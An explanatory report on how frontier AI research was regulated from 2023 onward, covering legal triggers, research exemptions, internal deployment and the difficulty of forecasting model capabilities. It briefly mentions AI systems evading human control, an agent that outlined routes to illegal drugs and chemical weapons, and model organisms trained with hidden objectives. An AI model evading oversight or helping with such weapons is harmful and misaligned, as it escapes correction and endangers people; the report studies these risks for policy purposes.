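# How frontier AI research was regulated in 2023, and the gaps in oversight of autonomous systems

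## AI research and its overseers in mid-2023

Frontier AI research is the building of AI models that match or exceed the best existing ones. Oversight of it means any rule or practice, binding or voluntary, that lets someone check a developer's work before it reaches the public. There was little such oversight in mid-2023. No major jurisdiction had a law in force that required a company to get permission, run a test or notify anyone before training a more capable model or running it internally as an autonomous agent. Many general laws still applied to AI companies, several legislatures were drafting more, and the companies had begun to make promises. How much these measures covered depends on how frontier models are developed.

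### Models, training runs and agents

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 paper from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. One of its examples was OpenAI's GPT-3. Earlier AI programs mostly did one job each. A foundation model can support a chatbot, a coding assistant and a search tool at once, so a defect in it passes to everything built on it.

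Such a model comes from a training run. To train a language model, computers repeatedly predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, they adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The largest runs last weeks or months. Engineers measure a run's size by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), written as a power of ten. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) cited 10^26 FLOP as an amount that perhaps exceeded every training run up to then. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that much arithmetic, and ten thousand such chips running constantly would need nearly four months.

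The most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, according to the same paper, and vastly less to run. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) also notes that building a model takes immense data and computation, while adapting one sometimes takes only a plain text interface. Few companies could afford to build a frontier model, so overseers had few developers to watch. But once a model's weights leaked or its owner published them, anyone who could rent the hardware could use the model.

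Anderljung and colleagues defined a frontier model as a foundation model that is at or beyond the current best and could therefore have dangerous capabilities that nobody has yet seen. Their examples were help for a non-expert in making a chemical or biological weapon, catastrophic cyberattacks, highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, and evasion of human control. They did not think that the models in use in July 2023 had such capabilities to a degree that threatened public safety, but they wanted the definition to cover the next generation because no one could reliably predict which model would reach that level. They conceded that the definition was too imprecise for a regulation.

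By itself, a language model only produces text. To let it act, a programmer adds a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser or code interpreter, returns the results to the model, keeps a memory of earlier steps, and repeats the loop. The combination is an agent, a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction. Anderljung and colleagues describe one research group that gave a language model internet access, the ability to run code, hardware documentation, and remote control of an automated laboratory. The group reported that in some cases the model would outline and carry out viable methods for making illegal drugs and chemical weapons.

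A model can do more with better tools even if its weights have not changed, just as a carpenter can, in the paper's comparison. A test of the bare model is therefore weak evidence about an agent that someone later builds from it. For this reason, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the "model" and the "system". The "model" is the architecture and weights, and the "system" also includes the prompts, databases and other settings around them, which strongly influence what it can do.

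### Training, internal use and release

A model's abilities are still developing during training. After training, the company uses the model internally for its own purposes, sometimes instead of releasing it. A model is released when outsiders get access to it, whether through a chatbot, a paid programming interface or a download of the weights.

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) distinguish internal use from development by whether the system is already performing tasks and generating value, even if nobody outside the company uses it. They were describing companies in 2025, where employees often used "helpful-only" versions that lacked the refusals trained into customer versions. A company could also give its own system permissions that no customer's chatbot had, such as write access to experimental code or the ability to launch training runs. Stix and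 colleagues expected that companies would never release a growing number of their most advanced systems.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues noted that developers were already using models internally, and having crowdworkers test them, before wide release, which blurred the line between development and deployment. They added that a company might never release some models broadly, and might instead use them to develop intellectual property that it could distribute by other means. A rule that applies only after release would not cover those models.

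### The events of 2023

The events that set the terms of the debate fell within little more than four months.

- 14 March: OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable language model up to then.
- Later in March: an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- 29 March: the UK government published a white paper on AI regulation.
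- Spring: programs such as Auto-GPT, which put GPT-4 in a scaffold, became the first popular agents.
- 16 May: a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI.
- 30 May: about 350 AI experts signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- 14 June: the European Parliament voted for its version of the AI Act, the EU's draft law on AI.
- 6 July: *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared, with a case for binding rules on the most capable models.
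- July: China issued interim measures on generative AI services.
- 21 July: the White House announced voluntary safety commitments by seven companies.

No pause followed the letter. The World Economic Forum's *How can we best navigate the frontier of AI regulation?* held that nobody had expected one and that the letter had achieved its real aim of bringing the worry into the mainstream. China's measures were the only binding rules on the list, and they covered services to the public.

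### Who the overseers were

Legislatures were still drafting AI laws in mid-2023. Writing on 17 July, Benizri, Evers and colleagues (2023) thought in *A Comparative Perspective on AI Regulation* that the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, had a good chance of passing by the end of the year but was unlikely to take effect before mid-2025. Its fines, up to 30 million euros or 6 percent of a company's global turnover, could not yet be imposed. In the meantime, the Commission was seeking a voluntary "AI Pact" with the industry.

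The US Congress held three hearings on AI in one week in May 2023, and members were asking whether developers should need a licence and whether the country needed a new agency. *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023), a survey by the law firm Covington dated 20 October, counted nearly three dozen hearings so far that year and more than 30 AI bills in that Congress, but found no consensus on substance or process.

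Standards bodies offered voluntary guidance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had published an AI Risk Management Framework, and in June it announced a working group on generative AI. The European Commission had asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to develop standards to support the coming AI Act. Anderljung and colleagues called standards for state-of-the-art foundation models "nascent" and thought that the field lacked a robust set of tests for dangerous capabilities. This gap is serious because companies need such tests to show that they comply with a standard.

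Sector regulators had enforcement powers, but not over how capable AI models could be. Four US agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, issued a joint statement that existing law covered discrimination and bias in automated systems. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, went much further and temporarily banned ChatGPT in March, after a breach exposed users' chat titles and payment information. It lifted the ban in April, once OpenAI had expanded its privacy policy and let European users opt out of having their personal data processed for training. The ban came quickly and changed OpenAI's conduct, but it had nothing to do with the model's capabilities. If OpenAI had kept ChatGPT for internal use, there would have been no customer payment details to leak.

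In mid-2023, oversight of frontier AI research was left to the companies themselves, which knew what was in training, chose what to test for and decided whether to carry on. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that regulators had limited insight into AI models and that most of the available information came from nongovernmental groups. They considered self-regulation an important first step but unlikely to be enough. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which gives that judgment some weight, though the paper notes that not every author endorsed every claim.

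### What "light-touch" meant

Light-touch regulation relies on voluntary guidance, existing general law and company self-restraint instead of binding rules made for the activity. In 2023, people used the phrase mostly to describe the United Kingdom's approach.

The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (29 March 2023) proposed no new legislation at first. It listed five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, and left existing regulators to apply them without a statutory duty to do so. It aimed to regulate the use of AI in a given context rather than the technology itself. Ministers feared that "a heavy-handed and rigid approach can stifle innovation", though they also wrote that large language models had developed "beyond expectations" over four years. For "high impact but low probability" risks, including existential risk from artificial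 general intelligence, they planned central monitoring and advice but no duty on developers.

Supporters used "light-touch" as praise. Clark (2023), in *In high-stakes AI regulation race, UK stresses innovation over EU's prescription*, observed that ministers had presented themselves as promoters of a light touch since Brexit. Science|Business' *The Ecosystem* (2023) reported that the plan was "going down well with companies". Much of the reasoning came from the UK government's *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023), in which the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, passed on industry's view that "there is a greater risk from regulating too early". The review never uses the words "light-touch", but press coverage did, including Computer Weekly's *Vallance review advocates light-touch regulation for emerging technologies*, which reported that the government had accepted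 the advice in full. Vallance also noted that relying on existing regulators was difficult in practice because more than ten of them had digital technologies in their remit and many struggled to hire people who understood AI.

The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells criticised the UK's plan in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*, contrasting it with growing calls for robust regulation, some from AI developers. On 7 June, Sanchez-Graells (2023) added in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* that even the Information Commissioner's Office, which would have to help apply the plan's principles, had pointed out shortcomings. Later in the year, the Institute for Government, a think tank, worried that light regulation at home could reduce the UK's influence if the US and the EU agreed on prescriptive rules. Hayward (2023), in *Is the government’s approach to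 AI hardening?*, noted on 13 June that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had advocated a light touch but now sounded warier of AI's dangers.

There was a fair case against regulating too early. Even Anderljung and colleagues, who wanted government intervention, warned that premature rules could become rigid and burden safety research. But the debate was largely about the use of AI in banks, hospitals and public offices. In mid-2023, nearly every government relied on general law and companies' self-restraint to govern research, including the training of new models. The EU did too, because its AI Act was still a draft.

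### The chain of oversight

For oversight of research to work, six things have to happen, roughly in this order:

1. A trigger: some event, such as the start of a training run above a certain size, brings the project under the rule.
2. A forecast: before the work begins, somebody estimates what the result will be able to do, so that the precautions fit.
3. A test: somebody measures what the model can in fact do, with a scaffold as well as without one.
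4. A decision to stop or go on: a person with the authority to halt the work compares the test results with limits that the company or the law fixed beforehand.
5. A report: the facts reach someone outside the company who can check that decision.
6. A sanction: a developer that skips a step pays for it.

A failure at an early step of oversight weakens the later steps. If nothing triggers the testing requirement, nobody has to run a test, and a regulator who receives no report has no facts on which to base a sanction.

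American law on dangerous pathogens has much of this chain. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, as Anderljung and colleagues describe it, the requirements apply once someone possesses a listed agent or toxin, even if they never sell or release it. Most people who hold, use or transfer these agents and toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules, carry out security risk assessments and submit to inspections.

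Suppose an AI company finished a training run in July 2023, expecting a somewhat better chatbot. When its staff put the model in a simple scaffold, they discovered that it could break into well-defended computer networks. They had not released it and wanted to keep using it to write code. Because the forecast was wrong, oversight depended on someone running the right test, someone being willing and able to halt the work, and someone outside the company hearing about it. Which of these safeguards existed in 2023, in law or in practice, for a system that turned out more capable than its builders expected? We start with what makes a law apply, since a law that does not yet apply cannot require any of them.

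## When the law began to apply to an AI system

A law on AI could begin to apply to a frontier developer when a training run starts, when the developer's own staff start using the finished model, or when the developer first supplies it to a customer. In mid-2023, nearly every rule in force or close to taking effect applied from the point of supply. The EU's AI Act, then still a draft, also covered a company's own use of a system.

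### The European Parliament's text

The European Parliament approved its version of the AI Act on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. It still had to negotiate a final text with the Commission and the national governments. The amendments, later printed in the EU's Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024), show at what point the law would have begun to apply to an AI system.

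The draft had two triggers, both taken from EU product law. A company places a system on the market when it first supplies it in the EU. It puts a system into service when it supplies it for first use, either to the organisation that will run it or "for own use on the Union market for its intended purpose". The Commission's 2021 proposal already contained the own-use wording. On a plain reading, a developer that ran its own system in its EU offices would have come under the Act without selling anything.

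The Act would exempt "research, testing and development activities regarding an AI system" until the developer placed the system on the market or put it into service. Developers would still have to respect fundamental rights and other EU law, and the Act would still cover tests in real-world conditions. Parliament also wanted the Commission to be able to write further rules against "existing and potential abuse" of the exemption, so members evidently expected some companies to define "research" too broadly.

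A recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law but do not create duties, called for a broader exclusion. It would cover systems developed solely for scientific research and development, and would not end when a system was released. Parliament's additions to Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, contained no matching clause.

A new Article 28b set out the duties for foundation models. Before making such a model available on the market or putting it into service, its provider (roughly, the company that developed it) would have had to show that it had identified and reduced "reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. It would also have had to test the model extensively during design and development, involve independent experts, document the risks it could not remove, and register the model in an EU database. These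 duties would also have applied to models given away under an open-source licence.

A provider could have assessed every "foreseeable" risk and still missed an ability that nobody expected. The separate duty to test might have revealed it, depending on how good the tests were.

The other weakness was that the legal deadline was release or first use, although much of the work that Article 28b required belonged to the development phase. The law firm Sidley called this "compliance-by-design" in *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI*. A company would have had to start early if it planned to sell its model, but not if it planned to keep it in the laboratory. Parliament defined "large training runs" as the production of a powerful model with computing resources above "a very high threshold", but neither the research exemption nor Article 28b used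 the term, and Parliament gave no figure for the threshold.

None of this was binding in June 2023. Parliament had raised the maximum fine to 40 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, but Sidley expected adoption around the turn of the year, followed by a grace period of 24 to 36 months. On that timetable, nobody could have enforced Article 28b before the end of 2025.

### China's Interim Measures

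China moved faster, though its new rules on generative AI were also still a draft in June 2023. The Cyberspace Administration, its internet regulator, published the draft on 11 April and issued the final version with six other government bodies on 13 July. The rules took effect on 15 August.

Under Article 2, China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply only to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. The article excludes companies, universities and other bodies that "research, develop, and use generative AI technology" without offering it to that public. The word "use" makes this exclusion broader than the European exemption. A Chinese company could train a model, turn it into an agent and have it do the company's work for years without being subject to the Measures.

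Zou and Zhang (2025) report in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* that the April draft of the rule was not restricted to public-facing services. After companies, academics and others commented, regulators narrowed the scope and cut some of the duties. The final version also put more weight on developing the industry. Zou and Zhang cite Liming Wang, a prominent Chinese legal scholar, who held that the greatest danger to China was falling behind technologically.

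Once a service is public, some of the provider's duties also cover how the model was trained. Article 7 requires providers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, obtain consent for personal information where the law demands it, and improve the quality of their training data. Inspectors can ask where the data came from. Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people also needs a security assessment and an entry in the state's register of algorithms. These rules mainly concern what a model tells the public. They would have given the authorities little basis for objecting to a model that could break into computer networks but never produced forbidden text.

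China had binding rules on AI services before the Interim Measures. The law firm Pillsbury lists one set on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, and another on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated text, images, audio and video), which took effect in January 2023. Both applied to internet information services. Under the older set, a provider whose service could influence opinion had to file its details within ten working days of starting the service, when the public was already using it.

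### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK government's white paper did not set a point at which the law began to apply to an AI system, because it created no duties. The regulators that were to apply its principles could act when someone used AI in a way that their existing powers covered, such as in a bank or a hospital. A general-purpose model in training belongs to no sector, so it was unclear which regulator should ask about it until someone put it to a specific use.

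According to Pillsbury, the government expected the principles might become enforceable later, but it had not named a body to run its planned central functions. Full implementation was at least a year away. The only measure aimed at the period before launch was a sandbox with £2 million of public funding, where companies that volunteered could try out new products and learn how the rules would apply to them.

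The United States had no AI statute. The closest thing to a rulebook was the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It sorts a company's work on risk into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and covers design and development as well as use. It advises companies to stop developing a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage them. The framework therefore covers earlier stages of a system's life than the Chinese measures did, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

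General laws already covered some uses of AI. According to Pillsbury, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, was applying the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its own founding statute to AI. These laws apply to things a company does to people, such as misleading a customer or discriminating against a borrower, so training a more capable model did not in itself trigger them.

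### An unreleased model in June 2023

Suppose that in June 2023 a company finishes training a successor to GPT-4. It puts the model in a scaffold with a code interpreter, a web browser and access to the company's files, and its engineers and office staff use the resulting agent in their work. The company has offices in all four jurisdictions and does not offer the model to anyone outside the company. The table shows which AI-specific duties arise, and when.

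| Jurisdiction | During training | When staff start using the agent | On release to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, law in force | None | None | None |
| EU, Parliament's text (not in force) | None while the research exemption lasts | Article 28b, if staff in the EU use the agent for real work | Article 28b |
| China | None | None | Algorithm filing and security assessment if the service can influence opinion; from 15 August, the Interim Measures as well |
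| UK | None | None | None |
| US | None | None | None |

Other laws still applied. If the training data held personal information, data protection law could apply to it, as it had to OpenAI's in Italy. If the office staff used the agent to screen job applicants, discrimination law covered the result. But no law in any of the four places required the company to tell an authority that the model existed, or to find out what the model could do before giving it access to the files.

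If Parliament's text had been law, the company in the second row would have had to meet Article 28b before its Paris staff began to rely on the agent, because that would have been first use for the intended purpose. The company's obvious defence would have been that the staff were only testing it. Testing was exempt, and Parliament had not fixed the point at which testing becomes use. Pistillo notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did. A company in that position could call all six months testing, and it would be partly right.

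Where the staff worked also mattered, because use by the Californian office alone would not have counted as the company's own use on the Union market. But Parliament's text also covered providers outside the EU that intended their system's output to be used there, so the company might still have come under the Act if it had sent the agent's work to Paris.

### Why lawmakers exempted research

The exemptions had respectable reasons, including academic freedom. The European Parliament wrote in its recital that the Act should "respect freedom of scientific research", and requiring universities to get official clearance for each experiment would have left them little of that freedom. Members were careful to protect research even into the uses of AI that they wanted to ban. Science|Business reported in June 2023 that legitimate research on manipulative systems was to remain lawful as long as it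 did not expose people to harm.

Safety research needs the same protection. Pistillo gives the example of "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault, such as a hidden objective, to study how the fault arises and whether they can detect it. A law that treated every dangerous model alike would restrict this work first, because the researchers intend the model to misbehave.

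The research exemption was also meant to limit compliance costs. Parliament's summary of the vote lists it under support for innovation and smaller companies. Developers train many models that they soon discard, and paperwork for each one would be hardest on those with the fewest lawyers.

Finally, product safety law is based on the assumption that harm arises in use. A model on a server does not injure anyone while no one is using it, and its risks depend on what people later do with it. Waiting until a product is ready also gives the regulator something definite to examine.

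Running a model inside the company is also a use, which weakens this last argument. An agent with access to a company's code and the internet can do damage even if the company has no customers for it. If harm arises in use, the law should apply from first use, whoever the user is. The EU's phrase "putting into service" comes close to that, but the argument cannot justify China's exclusion of internal use.

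The other difficulty is theft. A trained model is a set of files, and a thief who copies the weights before release can run the model without the safeguards the developer meant to add. The developer may never have placed a product on the market. A security duty that starts at release comes too late, because the weights are worth stealing as soon as training produces them.

The arguments from freedom and cost are stronger, but they mostly concern universities and small firms, which were not training successors to GPT-4. The problem was that lawmakers based the exemption on a project's stage or purpose, and by either test a doctoral student's small model and a training run costing tens of millions of dollars could look the same. Critics also say the categories are hard to apply. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* argues that the lines between laboratory development and real-world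 testing, and between scientific and commercial aims, often blur, which leaves room for misuse. A test based on size would have been better, because it would have exempted nearly all academic work while still covering the few projects that worried people.

### The research exemptions in the enacted AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 with two research exemptions. Article 2(8), which derives from Parliament's clause, exempts research, testing and development on AI systems or models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Like Parliament's clause, it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the Act omits the power Parliament had proposed to write rules against abuse. Article 2(6) makes the idea in Parliament's recital binding. It excludes any system or model that its maker "specifically developed" for scientific research and development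 and runs for that "sole purpose".

Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, thinks a company mostly could not use the research exemption in Article 2(6) for an agent that helps its researchers build the next model. The words "specifically" and "sole" rule out a general-purpose model that also writes the company's emails. The Act's recitals also distinguish scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which loses its exemption once the system is in service.

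The Act defines neither scientific research nor product research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law. In that law, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research means developing a product or scaling up its production. By analogy, a small model built to study how neural networks compute would count as scientific research, and a system that improves a company's training methods or makes its chips run more efficiently would count as product research.

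The analogy helps, but Pistillo acknowledges its limits. Some pure science, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is enormous, so scale alone cannot show whether a project is scientific research. Purpose is also hard to determine, because a general finding about learning may be used in a product the next year. EU data protection law interprets scientific research broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work, and a company's lawyers would surely cite that interpretation instead.

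### Internal use under the enacted Act

It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company. Article 2(1) applies to AI systems that a provider places on the market or puts into service. For general-purpose AI models (Parliament had called them foundation models), it mentions only placing on the market. The Act's definition of these models also excludes those that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Read alone, these provisions would put an unreleased model outside the Act.

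Pistillo argues for the opposite result in these steps:

1. A company that gives its model tools and a working environment has built an AI system.
2. When it supplies that system to its own staff in the EU, it puts the system into service, because the definition still includes own use.
3. According to recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market.
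4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply to the model inside the agent.

Another argument against the first reading is that the Act could then cover a company's modest internal tools but not its most capable model, which legislators can hardly have intended.

The argument depends most on its third step, which relies on Recital 97. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot override an article, a principle Pistillo relies on elsewhere against a different recital. Recital 97 also helps the company by exempting a provider from the duties when it uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo calls the whole matter an open question, which seems right, and the memorandum making this case had not yet gone through review.

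The European Commission has taken a middle position. According to the *General FAQ* on its guidelines, placing on the market includes using a model for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An agent that handles customers' billing problems or screens job applicants in Paris would probably qualify. It is much less clear whether the test covers an agent that helps design the next model, the internal use that most worries people who fear that AI systems could speed up their own development beyond human control. The next model will be a product, but the company could argue that its engineers would have built it anyway and that the agent only saved them time. California's Senate Bill 53, by contrast, expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use.

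The point at which Chinese law begins to apply to an AI system has hardly changed. Zou and Zhang describe mandatory security standards from February 2024, but these apply to providers of the same public-facing services. China had no comprehensive AI law when they wrote.

### Duties before release since August 2025

The AI Act now applies to the models it covers well before their release. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, though the rules are lighter for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies mainly by training compute, must also evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against theft.

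The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run" (quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) adds that the duties on risk assessment and cybersecurity apply throughout the lifecycle. The developer of any model bound for the EU market must therefore guard its weights during training, which answers the objection about theft for those models.

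The Commission also tried to keep academics outside the scope of the rules. It treats a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The 2023 exemption had no such test of size. According to the guidelines, the Commission changed the figure from its draft because several of the smaller models used as reference points came from non-commercial groups and served only for research.

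A voluntary code of practice sets out in more detail how a company can comply with the Act, but a company that does not sign may show compliance by other means. Signatories commit to assessing systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including during development, before the model reaches the market. They may continue to develop or use a model only if they judge those risks acceptable. Pistillo points out that the code includes the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, and that signatories are asked to report how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The Parliament's 2023 text had nothing this specific about how a company uses a model internally.

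All of this applies only if the model is within the Act's scope, however, and Pistillo warns against confusing whether the Act covers a model with when the duties begin. A company that intends to release a model in the EU has duties from the first day of pre-training, but one that intends to keep the model for itself can argue that it has none, even though the training run, the weights and the risk of theft are the same. If a company changes its plans partway through, the same project may come under the law or drop out of it because of a business decision that no outsider sees.

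If the company from June 2023 had the same agent and offices in the autumn of 2026 and planned a European release, it should have begun assessing risks when pre-training started. If it planned no European release and only its Californian staff used the agent, the Act very likely would not apply, unless the company sent the agent's output to Europe. If its Paris staff used the agent every day, whether the Act applies would depend on whether their work was essential to a product and whether a court accepted the argument from recital 97.

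Only the European Commission enforces these duties, and it can now test such arguments. It spent the first year helping providers comply, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to impose fines. Providers that had placed a model on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines do not bind providers and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A ruling on internal use would require a case, and the Commission would have to learn that the model exists before it could bring one.

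## Why developers could not predict what a model would be able to do

Even if a law applies from the first day of training, a developer can prepare only for abilities that it expects the model to have. In 2023 such expectations were unreliable. Anderljung and colleagues called this the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem", in which dangerous abilities can appear without warning, and go unnoticed, during development and after release. Developers could accurately forecast a model's average error in predicting text, but they could not reliably infer from it what the model would be able to do. Models also continued to gain abilities after training ended.

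### The scaling law

During training, engineers track a number called the loss. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every word fragment that could come next. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

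Loss falls in a regular way as developers spend more compute. The formula that describes this is a scaling law:

L(C) = aC^(−b) + c

- L is the loss at the end of training.
- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- a is a constant that sets the size of the part of the loss that compute can reduce.
- b is a positive constant that sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows.
- c is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute the developer uses, because no one can predict text perfectly.

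Engineers train a series of small models, measure the loss of each, and find the values of a, b and c that fit the results. They then use the formula and the planned compute of the large model to predict its loss. Loss falls slowly but steadily as compute grows. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published scaling laws and reports that b is about 0.05 in nearly all studies that leave out the constant c. With that value, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and 10,000 times lowers it by about 37 percent.

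### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) contains the best-known public test of this method on a frontier model. OpenAI fitted the law to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without looking at partial results, it predicted with high accuracy the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data.

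OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems solved by writing short Python functions, which is closer to measuring an ability. The company set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It registered its predictions before training finished, using only information from before the run. They were very accurate for the group that OpenAI's report shows in detail and almost as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

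OpenAI used the method only on problems that every model in the series could solve at least once in a large number of attempts, because very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. Engineers therefore could not use it to predict when a larger model would gain an ability that the small models lacked altogether. Many of the abilities that worry regulators, such as breaking into a well-defended network, could be of this kind.

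OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 Technical Report that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. The task requires a model to judge whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Accuracy had been falling as models grew, so the trend suggested that GPT-4 would do badly, but GPT-4 reversed it. GPT-4 also scored in about the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10 percent, and OpenAI did not claim to have forecast that improvement.

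In 2023, OpenAI had the most impressive forecasts of any company, but it still regarded predicting capabilities as an unsolved problem. It wrote that accurate prediction was important for safety, planned to register forecasts before large training runs began, and hoped that other developers would do the same.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Before GPT-4 was released, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defined an ability as "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph of performance against compute, the score for such an ability stays near chance over several orders of magnitude and then rises steeply. Developers who saw only the flat part could not know whether the score would rise, or at what scale.

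GPT-3 models, for example, scored near zero on three-digit addition until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Google's LaMDA models did not make the jump until about 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold for one company's models was a poor guide to another's.

GPT-3's developers also misjudged how to give a model an ability it lacked, even with its test results to work from. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suspected that the architecture was at fault and proposed training a model of similar size with a different one. Google later trained PaLM, a much larger model of the same general type as GPT-3, with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. It beat chance, which showed that more scale was enough.

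*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps came from how researchers scored the models. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets a point only if all five digits are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores about 3 percent. At 80 percent per digit it scores 33 percent, and at 95 percent it scores 77 percent. The score rises sharply even if accuracy per digit improves gradually. If researchers count wrong digits instead, the improvement looks gradual, with the average falling from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25.

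Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by counting errors, the curves became smooth. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but added many more test questions, even the small models did better than chance, so their apparent scores of zero were partly a result of too few questions. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified on BIG-Bench, a large benchmark, appeared under two scoring rules that give no partial credit. Schaeffer's team also produced "emergent" abilities in simple image networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

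Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They measured the loss on six of their BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved in small models even while the scores stayed flat. But they noted that this did not let them predict the scale at which an ability would appear. They also thought that the lack of partial credit could not fully explain the jumps, since some occurred on multiple-choice tasks with no intermediate steps. The mirage paper argues that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, so the probability a model gives the right option can rise long before it becomes the highest and the score improves.

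In an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about emergence. He was more cautious in his paper, claiming only that some of the reported abilities appear to be mirages and allowing that others might be real.

Later work supports the cautious version. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on some tasks begins to improve only once the loss falls below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained to do addition that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of a training run. The models' results fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous measure of error. If large models behave the same way, a developer could repeat a training run with only the seed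 changed and get an ability that the earlier model lacked. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all.

### Why regulators still had a problem

The outcome of this argument hardly matters to a regulator. Anderljung and colleagues replied to the mirage paper in July 2023 that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that count. For a self-driving car, the important measure is how often it crashes. A cyberattack either gets into a network or fails, and a defender whose network has been breached gains nothing from learning that last year's model got four fifths of the way.

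A smooth measure could still give advance warning of the jump, but someone has to choose it beforehand. Anderljung and colleagues ask whether a wrong answer in mathematics is "less wrong" when the number is closer to the correct one or when the model made only one mistaken operation. Different choices lead to different forecasts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same objection and adds that the smooth measure may be a product of hindsight, because researchers look for it after seeing the jump.

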